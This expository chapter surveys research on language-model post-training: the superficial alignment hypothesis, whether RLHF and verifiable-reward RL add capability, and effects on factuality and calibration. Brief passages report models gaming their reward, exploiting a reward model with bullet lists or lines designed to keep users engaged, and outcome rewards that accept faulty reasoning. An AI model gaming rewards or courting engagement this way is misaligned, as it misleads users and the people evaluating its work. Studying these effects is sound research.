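GPT-4's exam results fit what *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining, and that later training teaches it which of the many kinds of text it has already seen to imitate when it answers people. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.

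To test this, they trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, using only SFT. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from a collection of language tasks. The requests varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. Crowdworkers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. The table shows how often the crowdworkers preferred LIMA's answer or saw no significant difference.

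| Compared with | LIMA equal or better |
|---|---|
| DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF | 65% |
| Google's Bard | 58% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |

LIMA also beat a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples. In experiments with a smaller model, Zhou and colleagues found that more varied prompts and better answers helped, but adding more examples of the same sort did not.

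These results are good evidence that a strong base model needs little data to give answers people like, but weaker evidence about capability. Zhou and colleagues wrote 230 of the test prompts and took the other 70 from a Reddit forum, and crowdworkers judged which answer was better overall, with no set of correct answers to check against. DaVinci003 and LIMA also had different base models, so the comparison can't show how much RLHF added. The hypothesis also covers SFT and training with checkable rewards, so it gives no reason to single out RLHF.

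### Prompts in place of training

If later training only selects a style, a prompt might have the same effect. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first measured how much this training had changed a model's choice of words. They had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, an RLHF model, answer 1,000 requests. At each token, they gave the base model everything the chat model had written so far and checked where the chat model's next token ranked among the base model's predictions.

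The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The lower-ranked tokens were mostly stylistic or cautionary, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot". In one example about a dog breed, the breed's name and the facts about its size were all among the base model's first choices. The two models agreed more often later in an answer.

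This method makes the models look more alike than they would if they wrote separately, because the base model is given the chat model's opening words, which already commit it to answering, and doesn't carry forward mistakes it would have made earlier. A small share of tokens can also matter a lot, since 7.8% of a 200-token answer is about 16 tokens and one wrong digit is enough to ruin a calculation.

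Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour from base models without further training. Their prompt, URIAL, has a general description of a good assistant and three sample answers, about 1,000 tokens in all. Each answer opens by engaging with the question, goes through its points in order and closes with a summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the results from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety.

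| Base model | Plain template | URIAL prompt | Developer's trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |

For the stronger base models, the prompt matched or beat the developer's training. But Lin and colleagues found that open models, with or without training, were still weak at coding and mathematics, and they don't recommend replacing training with a prompt for every task.

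On MT-Bench, Zhao and colleagues found a larger gap. The base version of Llama 3 70B scored 6.40 with the URIAL prompt, while its developer's fine-tuned version scored 8.74. Adding more good examples stopped helping after about 10 to 30. Part of URIAL's apparent success came from how Lin and colleagues sampled the answers. With the same sampling settings and no examples, a Mistral base model scored about 6.6 on opening requests, close to the 7.0 it reached with URIAL.

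Zhao and colleagues also varied the examples in the prompt. Leaving out the questions but keeping the sample answers hardly changed Mistral's score (6.94 against 6.99). Using answers to unrelated kinds of request lowered it to 4.13. So for conversation, a prompt seems to work largely by showing the model the right style of answer, as the hypothesis predicts.

### Where more examples keep helping

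In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) object that these experiments mainly measure conversation, where style matters a lot. They trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples each and tested them on mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require combining several facts. Accuracy kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly in proportion to D^(1/b), where b is a constant fitted to each model and task.

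They also sorted the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after about 100 examples, which is consistent with the hypothesis. Reasoning errors kept falling as the models saw more examples, and they accounted for nearly all the variation in the total number of errors.

One experiment compared two copies of Llama 3 8B, one trained on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and the other on 1,000 solved problems from the task. GPT-4o judged which copy gave better answers.

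| | LIMA examples | Task examples |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics: accuracy | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| School mathematics: win rate | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Questions combining facts: accuracy | 21% | 36% |
| Questions combining facts: win rate | 20% | 57% |

When GPT-4o judged mathematics answers, it almost always preferred the copy that got most problems wrong, because that copy answered like a chatbot. This supports the second premise of the common claim, at least when the judge is a model. It also undermines the win rates used as evidence of LIMA's success, since a model may have a high win rate on mathematics problems even when its answers are wrong.

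The task examples may have taught the model to write out intermediate steps rather than new mathematics. A prompt with worked examples could have done the same, and part of the 32-point difference would then disappear in a comparison that used one. All this training was SFT, so the experiment challenges the general idea that later training is superficial but provides no direct evidence about learning from preferences.

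### Measuring superficiality by program length

Much of this dispute comes from different standards of success. Lin and colleagues wanted to know whether a prompt can get good answers, while Raghavendra and colleagues wanted to know whether a few examples can get the best possible score. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a measure that makes the target score explicit:

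C(task, score | model) = the length of the shortest program that reaches the score on the task, given access to the model

The program may add a prompt, train the model on a small set of examples, or load an adapter, which is a set of extra parameters. Its length includes that prompt, those examples or those parameters. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks would need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

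No procedure can compute the shortest length in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs that worked. Their results are upper limits on the shortest length. They tested SmolLM3 3B and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 on school mathematics (GSM8K), English-to-French translation (FLORES) and following precise instructions that software can check (IFEval).

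Without help, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A program more than 270 times as large, at 151 kilobytes or about the size of an ordinary image file, raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs brought little further improvement. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that a small amount of information can be enough for a high score, but the highest possible score needs far more.

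A short program isn't necessarily easy to find. The measure leaves out the model itself, the standard software libraries, and all the computing and data used in the search. It also counts prompts and training examples only after the model has been used to compress them, so text the model already predicts well adds very little to the length.

Another definition of "superficial" leads to a different conclusion. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as what a model can gain when training changes only its final layer, which turns internal activity into scores for tokens. By that standard, mathematical reasoning takes more than superficial knowledge. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that changing this layer gives neither short programs nor high accuracy, and they see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to that layer.

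The same method can measure what happens after pretraining. With random parameters, the best program found for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 solved 1.1% of the mathematics problems. With the pretrained model, the best score was 67.6%, but that took a program of about 5 million bits. After the rest of training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made almost no difference, because the model already performed close to its best. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that later training makes it easy to reach.

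Their own results suggest that later training did more than this. For SmolLM3, the best mathematics score they could find rose from 58.4% before that training to 82.8% after it, and the best score on precise instructions rose from 49.6% to 70.5%. A better search might have found equally high scores in the pretrained model, but no program they tried did. The later stages of both models' training also included training data for these two tests, which could explain part of the improvement. Because Olmo 3's later training combined SFT, DPO and checkable rewards, none of these changes can be credited to preference training alone.

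### A proof that RLHF cannot exceed the base model

Lv and colleagues go further than these experiments and argue that RLHF can't, even in principle, take a model beyond what its base model can do. They assume that preferred answers come from a reweighted version of the base model. They also count a model as able to answer a question if the correct answer has any probability above zero, a condition that nearly every language model meets.

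The condition is so easy to meet because a model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … )

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so a base model gives every token, and therefore every answer, a positive probability. By this definition, the base model already has every ability, so RLHF can't add any.

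The definition also implies that pretraining adds no capability, which few people would accept. A model with random parameters that gives each of 100,000 tokens about the same probability would write a particular correct answer of 20 tokens about once in 10^100 tries. Since that chance is above zero, the definition counts the untrained model as already able to answer.

Probabilities can be zero in practice, because computers round extremely small numbers down to zero and developers often exclude unlikely tokens when sampling. Reinforcement learning can't reward an excluded answer, though training on other prompts may make it likely enough to appear later. The preferred answer in a DPO pair may also come from a person or a stronger model rather than the starting model. Training can then raise the probability of an answer the starting model would practically never have written.

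Lv and colleagues also introduce their own preference method and report that it equals or exceeds existing methods on mathematics and reasoning tests. Such an improvement doesn't count as a gain in capacity under their definition, because a model that comes to answer correctly more often already had a probability above zero of doing so.

A more useful definition would set a minimum chance of success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds for this chance on each question. A correct answer is practically impossible below the lower threshold, and the model solves the question reliably above the upper one. Between the two, a success may be a lucky guess. If the upper threshold is 50%, a model with a 2% chance per try lacks the capability, and training that raises the chance to 80% gives it the capability.

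The mathematics of RLHF allows this. Going from 2% to 80% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 196. If all wrong answers earn the same reward, then under the reweighting formula the correct answer must earn 5.3 points more than they do at β = 1, which means that raters prefer it in 99.5% of comparisons. At β = 0.1, it needs to earn only 0.53 points more, which means that raters prefer it in 63% of comparisons. But if a persuasive wrong answer earned more reward than the correct one, its probability would rise relative to the correct answer's, as in the four-answer example.

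## Reasoning: rewards for preferred answers and rewards for correct ones

Raters don't always reward a correct answer more than a wrong one, but on tasks where a program can check the answer, the program does.

### How training on checkable rewards works

For each problem, the model writes several solutions, usually with its reasoning before the answer. A program called a verifier gives a solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Besides correct final answers and passed tests, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists valid proofs, satisfied constraints and simulator scores as usable signals.

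A common algorithm for the next step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each solution with the others for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The effect is stronger when the advantage is further from zero.

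Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six of the eight are correct, the advantages become 0.58 and −1.73, so training reinforces a correct solution more strongly when correct solutions are rare.

If all eight solutions are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens often with hard problems. When the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct solution.

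The verifier usually checks only the final answer, so faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer earns full reward. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests for this by cutting the reasoning short to see whether the model's answer changes, and by having a second model work out the answer from the reasoning alone. As the title indicates, rewarding the outcome doesn't ensure that the reasoning passes either test.

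GRPO doesn't require a verifier, because a reward model's scores fit into the same formula. Preference training can also use a verifier's judgments.

### Preference pairs labelled by correctness

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B Chat on school mathematics problems without having people compare its answers. The model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems. The researchers paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that didn't, and marked the correct one as preferred. They trained the model on 55,000 to 60,000 pairs using DPO with an extra term, then had the new model write fresh solutions and repeated the process.

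They used the same method for multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge) and competition mathematics (MATH). The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training | School mathematics | Science | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the chat model | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the model's own correct solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| Ordinary DPO on the pairs | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
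| DPO with the extra term, first round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO with the extra term, last round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

The extra term made a large difference because DPO's loss depends only on how the winner's probability changes relative to the loser's. If the winner becomes half as likely and the loser a tenth as likely, the loss falls as much as if the winner had become five times as likely and the loser had stayed the same. On the school problems, ordinary DPO made the correct solutions less likely. The extra term penalizes the model for giving the winner a low probability. SFT on correct solutions, by contrast, made both the correct and the wrong solutions more likely.

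Other work suggests that the choice of algorithm matters less when every algorithm can use the label properly. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with six reinforcement learning algorithms, rewarding the model for correct answers in each case. Accuracy on MATH 500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 34.5% to between 73.5% and 75.6%, depending on the algorithm.

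Pang and colleagues report that earlier methods of repeated preference training, which used more general preferences, improved reasoning only modestly or made it worse. Their own experiment shows that preference training can substantially improve one-try accuracy on reasoning problems when the preferred answer is the correct one. It doesn't isolate the effect of choosing answers by correctness, because they didn't test more general preferences with their own loss.

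### A preference reward for answers written after reasoning

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) kept the long written reasoning typical of training with checkable rewards but used a reward model trained on human preferences. The language model reasoned before replying, and the reward model scored only the reply. The training prompts were about 7,500 requests from real conversations. They also trained a second version of each language model in the same way but without the reasoning.

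Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 44.0 on three chat tests with reasoning and 35.8 without it, while Qwen2.5 7B Instruct averaged 39.2 and 31.8. Language models judged these tests, but human judges in a smaller evaluation also preferred the version of a Llama model that reasoned.

Rewarding preferred answers changed how the Llama model reasoned, even though the reward model was not given the reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, the Llama model tended to plan its answer section by section. Afterwards, it more often listed the requirements first, grouped related ideas and went back to revise earlier parts of the plan.

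This is evidence that preferences can train reasoning as well as style, but it doesn't show that they can replace checkable rewards in mathematics. On MATH 500, preference training preserved or improved accuracy, but models that reasoned did not do substantially better than those that didn't. Training on an equal mixture of chat and mathematics prompts, with a suitable reward for each, improved performance on both.

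The results also depended heavily on the reward model. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained a Llama base model, its chat average was 14.8 with a weaker reward model, 35.4 with their usual one and 39.0 with a stronger one. Models without reasoning exploited the reward by overusing surface features such as bullet lists. Those with reasoning still exploited it, but in subtler ways, such as adding lines designed to keep the user engaged.

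### Whether checkable rewards add ability

Yue and colleagues provide the main evidence for Verma's view that reinforcement learning only strengthens what a model can already do. They compared models before and after training with checkable rewards on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one or a few tries, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries.

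The table shows one of their experiments, in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Solved in one try | Solved at least once in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 contest, the starting model solved 23 at least once, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others. The starting model's success doesn't seem to come from lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read its solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely solved, and for 24 of them found at least one solution with valid reasoning.

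Some of the later decline in the table may be due to overfitting to a small training set. Between steps 150 and 450, one-try accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the test problems. Adding a KL penalty left one-try accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much lower, so it didn't help preserve the range of problems the model could solve.

A model can become more accurate while its pass@k falls. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three questions. One model has a 50% chance of answering each correctly, and another has a 90% chance on two of them and a 0.3% chance on the third. The second is more accurate on average (60% against 50%), but its pass@256 is 85%, compared with practically 100% for the first.

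Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real model, Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 billion parameters. Training with checkable rewards raised its accuracy on MATH 500 from 62.6% to 74.8% in one set of measurements and from 60.6% to 74.2% in another. Its pass@256, the share of questions it solved at least once in 256 tries, was 97.2% before training and 97.0% after. This test couldn't have revealed much new ability, because the untrained model failed to solve only 14 of the 500 questions in 256 tries.

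Their more informative result is that questions the model already answered correctly fairly often were more likely to improve than questions it rarely answered correctly. Of the questions it had answered correctly in 65 to 128 of 256 tries, 83% moved into a higher band. Of the 18 it had answered correctly only one to four times, four moved up, 11 stayed in the same band and three dropped to zero. Kim and colleagues attribute this to how GRPO learns. The model's eight solutions to a hard question are usually all wrong, so that question has no influence on training, while easier questions in the same batch change the parameters that the model uses for all of them. Chance could also explain some of the drops to zero, since a question with a true success rate of 1 in 256 has a 37% chance of getting no correct answers in another 256 tries.

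### Evidence that training does more than sharpen

If reinforcement learning only made a model favour its most likely answers more strongly, sampling differently from the base model should have the same effect. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. They raised the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power and rescaled, so odds of 2 to 1 became 16 to 1. This increased accuracy on MATH 500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning increased it to 84.4%. On harder AIME problems, the sampling method gave no consistent gain. The test isn't conclusive, because the method only approximates the intended probabilities and left more of the AIME solutions without a final answer.

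They then let the base model write the solutions but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of tokens. On 120 AIME problems, accuracy was 10.0% for the base model, 18.4% with the replacements and 19.3% for the trained model. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised accuracy to 13.2%.

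The replacements also preserved more of the base model's variety. With 256 tries, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. So most of the improvement came from a small number of choices, which the model could benefit from without losing as much coverage. The experiment doesn't show that the choices were new to the base model, which may have ranked the same tokens second or third.

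Kim and colleagues have other evidence that the trained model's solutions differ from the untrained model's. Learning to imitate its own correct solutions raised the untrained model's accuracy on MATH 500 by only 0.8 points, while learning to imitate the trained model's correct solutions raised it by 11.6 points, almost matching reinforcement learning. They conclude that reinforcement learning produced better solutions that the model could not write before. But Yue and colleagues, who checked only two problems, found that the base model gave high probabilities to a trained model's solutions.

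Some of the training may change the model's internal processing very little. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that checkable rewards change the probabilities of a model's outputs but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. This weakens the case that models improve by representing such errors better, but users still get more correct answers.

### When training reaches new problems

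*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) concluded, contrary to Yue and colleagues, that longer and carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve, according to the summary in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would eventually do this.

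Cai and colleagues tried to avoid groups in which every solution is wrong. They sampled 256 solutions per problem to find which problems were at or just beyond the model's limit. For 20 of these problems, a stronger model wrote worked solutions, which the smaller model learned to imitate before reinforcement learning began. The researchers repeated this cycle three times with each of five models.

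On average, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary training with checkable rewards lowered it by 0.5 points. The effect of ordinary training varied widely by model. It raised pass@256 for Qwen3-8B on all three tests, including from 12.2% to 36.7% on AIME 2025, but lowered it for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on all three. Whether a study finds that training adds or removes ability can therefore depend on the starting model.

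With the teacher's help, the five models solved 226 of the 538 problems that they had failed in all 256 tries. They also failed 38 that they had solved before. Some of the improvement may come from adapting to the test conditions, because one of the five was already a reasoning model but initially solved a surprisingly low 15% of MATH 500 in one try.

The teacher's solutions also gave the student outside information. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model had a higher pass@k than its base model for every number of tries, k. Kim and colleagues saw the same with a model trained on 800,000 such solutions, but not when they limited the training to problems the student could already sometimes solve. They first concluded that pass@k improves only when the teacher supplies new knowledge, but in a later summary, *RLVR vs. Distillation*, they call this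 a conjecture.

Two other results suggest that outside help isn't always necessary. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning from a pretraining checkpoint improved both pass@1 and pass@32. It suggests that other studies found no such expansion because their models had already seen solutions to the same questions during SFT. This can't be the whole explanation, since Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments started from base models without SFT. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), ordinary GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve but newly solved 5.4%, a substantial gain that the small net loss conceals.

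Some reported losses are too small to interpret. Verma concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" ability, based on a run in which Qwen3-14B's pass@1 rose 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a test of 30 problems, that fall would amount to one problem.

According to most of this evidence, checkable rewards, like preferences, mainly change how often a model gives answers it could already produce. The advantage of checkable rewards in mathematics is that they make correct answers more common.

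### Transfer from mathematics to other tasks

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model on mathematics also improves its other abilities. They trained two copies of the Qwen3-14B base model on the same mathematics problems, one through SFT on a larger model's correct solutions and the other through GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The table shows both models' scores in percent.

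| | Base | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

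The two copies scored similarly in mathematics, but SFT damaged several other skills that reinforcement learning preserved or improved. Reinforcement learning also changed the model's token probabilities much less. Some of the gains may reflect better formatting more than better reasoning, since base scores as low as 10% suggest that the model often failed to answer in the expected form.

Huan and colleagues first attributed the difference to reinforcement learning. In its 2026 conference abstract, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* instead credits "on-policy" training, in which the model learns from solutions it has written itself. It transferred well even when the signal came from supervised learning. Pang and colleagues' method is nearly on-policy, because the model wrote nearly all the solutions in each round's pairs.

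Bhaskar and colleagues tested several models trained for mathematics, and all of them scored below the group's own models on chat and creative writing. Most of the mathematics models had learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions, but one, based on Qwen2.5-7B, had learned through reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. Its scores on the three chat tests average 16, compared with −20 for the base model (one of the tests allows negative scores). The same base model reached 24 when trained with a preference reward and 29 when it also reasoned before answering. Mathematics training seems to have improved the model's conversation a lot, but less than training aimed at conversation did.

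### Reasoning in late 2026

Most of these experiments used open models with no more than 32 billion parameters, on problems with known answers. By late 2026, the strongest AI systems were solving previously unsolved problems. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026) that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (LessWrong, December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

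A model can't have copied the solution to an open problem from its pretraining text. But a proof doesn't show whether pretraining, reinforcement learning or many attempts made it possible, so these results don't settle the dispute over pass@k. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes reinforcement learning for reasoning as central to systems of 2024 to 2026, including OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. DeepSeek-R1's developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without SFT, and many of the open experiments copied this approach. These accounts describe the general method, not how much it contributed to a particular proof.

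Progress has been less even on tasks without a clear test of success. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They cite their own evaluations of whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research, in which expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues describe these as first results and plan to repeat the evaluations with newer models.

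The available rewards are one plausible reason for such a gap. A program can check a proof or run a test thousands of times, but judging whether a research question was worth asking takes an expert, or a reward model that imitates one. Bhaskar and colleagues' results suggest that preference rewards can also improve reasoning on open-ended tasks if the reward model is good enough. A publicly available reward model was sufficient for everyday requests. For research, the reward model would have to give high scores to good work unlike anything in its training data, and learned rewards are least reliable on such work.

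## Factual accuracy, calibration and admitting ignorance

Factual questions fall between mathematics problems and open-ended research in how easily answers can be checked. A program can compare a one-word answer with a reference answer, but it can't easily check a page of prose that makes 50 separate claims. Training for accuracy also aims to get a model to admit when it doesn't know something.

### Five parts of accuracy

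People use "accuracy" for at least five abilities, and training can improve one while damaging another:

- **Knowing a fact** means that some suitable prompt can bring it out. A model knows the capital of Australia if it picks Canberra from a list after seeing a few worked examples.
- **Stating a fact** means giving it in reply to a plain question.
- **Resisting a common falsehood** means not answering "Sydney", although many people believe it.
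- **Keeping to a supplied text** means adding nothing that the text doesn't contain. A summary of an article that never names the capital shouldn't name it either, even correctly.
- **Declining when unsure** means admitting ignorance of, say, who was mayor of a small town in 1950, instead of inventing a name.

RLHF left GPT-4's exam scores almost unchanged on average, and those scores mainly measure what the model knows. The other four abilities depend more on which of several possible answers a model gives, so preference training can help or harm them more.

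### Keeping to a supplied text

Ouyang and colleagues measured this ability on "closed-domain" requests, such as summarizing a passage or answering questions about it. Contractors marked answers that contained information that wasn't in the request. GPT-3 made something up in 41% of its answers and InstructGPT in 21%. This looks like good evidence that RLHF makes models more truthful.

However, the comparison includes the SFT stage. OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT put the rate of invented material at 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the SFT model and 17.2% for InstructGPT. (The paper's 21% may differ because it combines models of several sizes.) SFT removed most of the invented material, and the model trained on preferences invented material more than twice as often as the SFT model.

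Length may be one reason. A short answer is less likely to contain false claims, and raters who like detail may reward added details without checking them against the passage.

A more recent experiment on summaries of Reddit posts supports the same conclusion. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) compared RLHF based on people's overall preferences with DPO based on factual consistency. The first three columns of numbers give AlignScore scores, an automatic measure of how well the source supports the summary (higher is better). The last column shows how often ChatGPT chose the consistency-trained model's summary over the RLHF model's.

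| | Starting model | RLHF | DPO for consistency | Win rate of DPO over RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 | 40.4% |
| GPT-J | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 | 39.2% |

The researchers made the consistency pairs by having each model write two summaries, which often differed by only a few words. Two automatic checkers scored both summaries, and the researchers kept a pair only if the checkers agreed on which was better. This removed about 30% of the pairs. Neither checker was reliable alone, and training with just one sometimes lowered Llama's score.

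ChatGPT tended to prefer the RLHF summaries because they contained more detail. The consistency-trained models left out some details, which reduced the risk of error. The common claim predicts this conflict between detail and accuracy, but both kinds of model learned from preferences. They differ mainly in what the judge was comparing.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Llama 3.2 had been through RLHF before the experiment, and the two methods used different algorithms as well as different labels. FactCC, a second automatic measure, gave GPT-J a slightly higher score after RLHF than before (34.1 against 30.9), though its results for the other two models were consistent with AlignScore's.

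### Resisting common falsehoods

The preference stage had the opposite effect on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 short questions built around misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The test scores whether answers are true and whether they are informative, because a model could avoid every falsehood by always replying "I have no comment".

The table shows Ouyang and colleagues' results, in percent, for the 175-billion-parameter models at each training stage. All the prompts included six sample questions with answers. In the lower two rows, the prompt also told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain.

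| | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF without pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 28.4 | 51.5 | 75.5 | 71.2 |
| True and informative | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| True, told to be certain | 43.8 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 61.0 |
| True and informative, told to be certain | 24.2 | 20.6 | 58.8 | 31.5 |

SFT nearly doubled the share of true answers, but almost all of the increase came from uninformative answers. The preference stage raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 27.1% to 75.2%. A preference reward can therefore make a model more accurate on questions of this kind, even without a program to check the facts.

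The likely explanation is that GPT-3's training data contained both the myths and their corrections. A model that predicts web text will repeat a popular myth because people often write it. If raters recognize the myth and mark it down, training makes the model more likely to give a correction it could already produce. This would make its answers more accurate without adding new facts to the model.

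The size of the gain is uncertain. Language models trained for the purpose scored the answers in the table, whereas human evaluations in the same paper showed what Ouyang and colleagues call "small but significant" improvements over GPT-3.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and RLHF then improved its score greatly. But OpenAI didn't check whether its RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of the improvement may come from the model having seen them.

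The lower rows of the table show results when the models were told to decline to answer unless certain. This instruction cut false answers from 24.5% to 5.6% for the RLHF model trained without pretraining text, but it also eliminated some good answers. InstructGPT became less truthful when the instruction was added to sample questions, although it did well (81.5% true) with the instruction alone. Its ability to decline on request evidently depended on details of the prompt.

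A model that resists familiar myths can still accept other false assumptions. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it wrote that some experts believe this helps the brain come out of its altered state. They suspect that few of the training prompts contained false premises, which would have given raters little chance to penalize such answers.

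### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% turn out to be right 70% of the time. To measure this, researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

OpenAI reported that the GPT-4 base model had a calibration error of 0.007 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and professional subjects, and 0.074 after RLHF. On average, the model's confidence was off by less than one percentage point before RLHF and by more than seven after it. This is probably the best-known evidence that RLHF harms accuracy in some sense.

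The increase may not mean that GPT-4 lost knowledge, since a reward for truth could also produce it. Suppose a base model faces many similar questions with two options each. It gives the likelier option 70% probability, and that option is correct 70% of the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Developers then train it with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but it can't learn to tell the questions apart any better.

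The more likely option gets an average reward of 0.7 and the other gets 0.3. With β = 0.1, the formula for the optimal trained model multiplies the more likely option's odds by exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55, which raises its probability from 70% to 99%.

The accuracy of sampled answers rises from 58% to 70% because the model now nearly always gives its best guess. But it assigns that guess a 99% probability, which overstates its chance of being right by 29 points. The options are still ranked in the same order, so the score doesn't change on a test that takes the most probable option. This is how GPT-4's exam average could hold steady while its calibration got worse.

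Rescaling the probabilities could fix the model in this example, since 99% confidence always corresponds to 70% accuracy. Real miscalibration may be less regular. Most users never see token probabilities and instead judge a model's confidence from its wording, which can be wrong in other ways.

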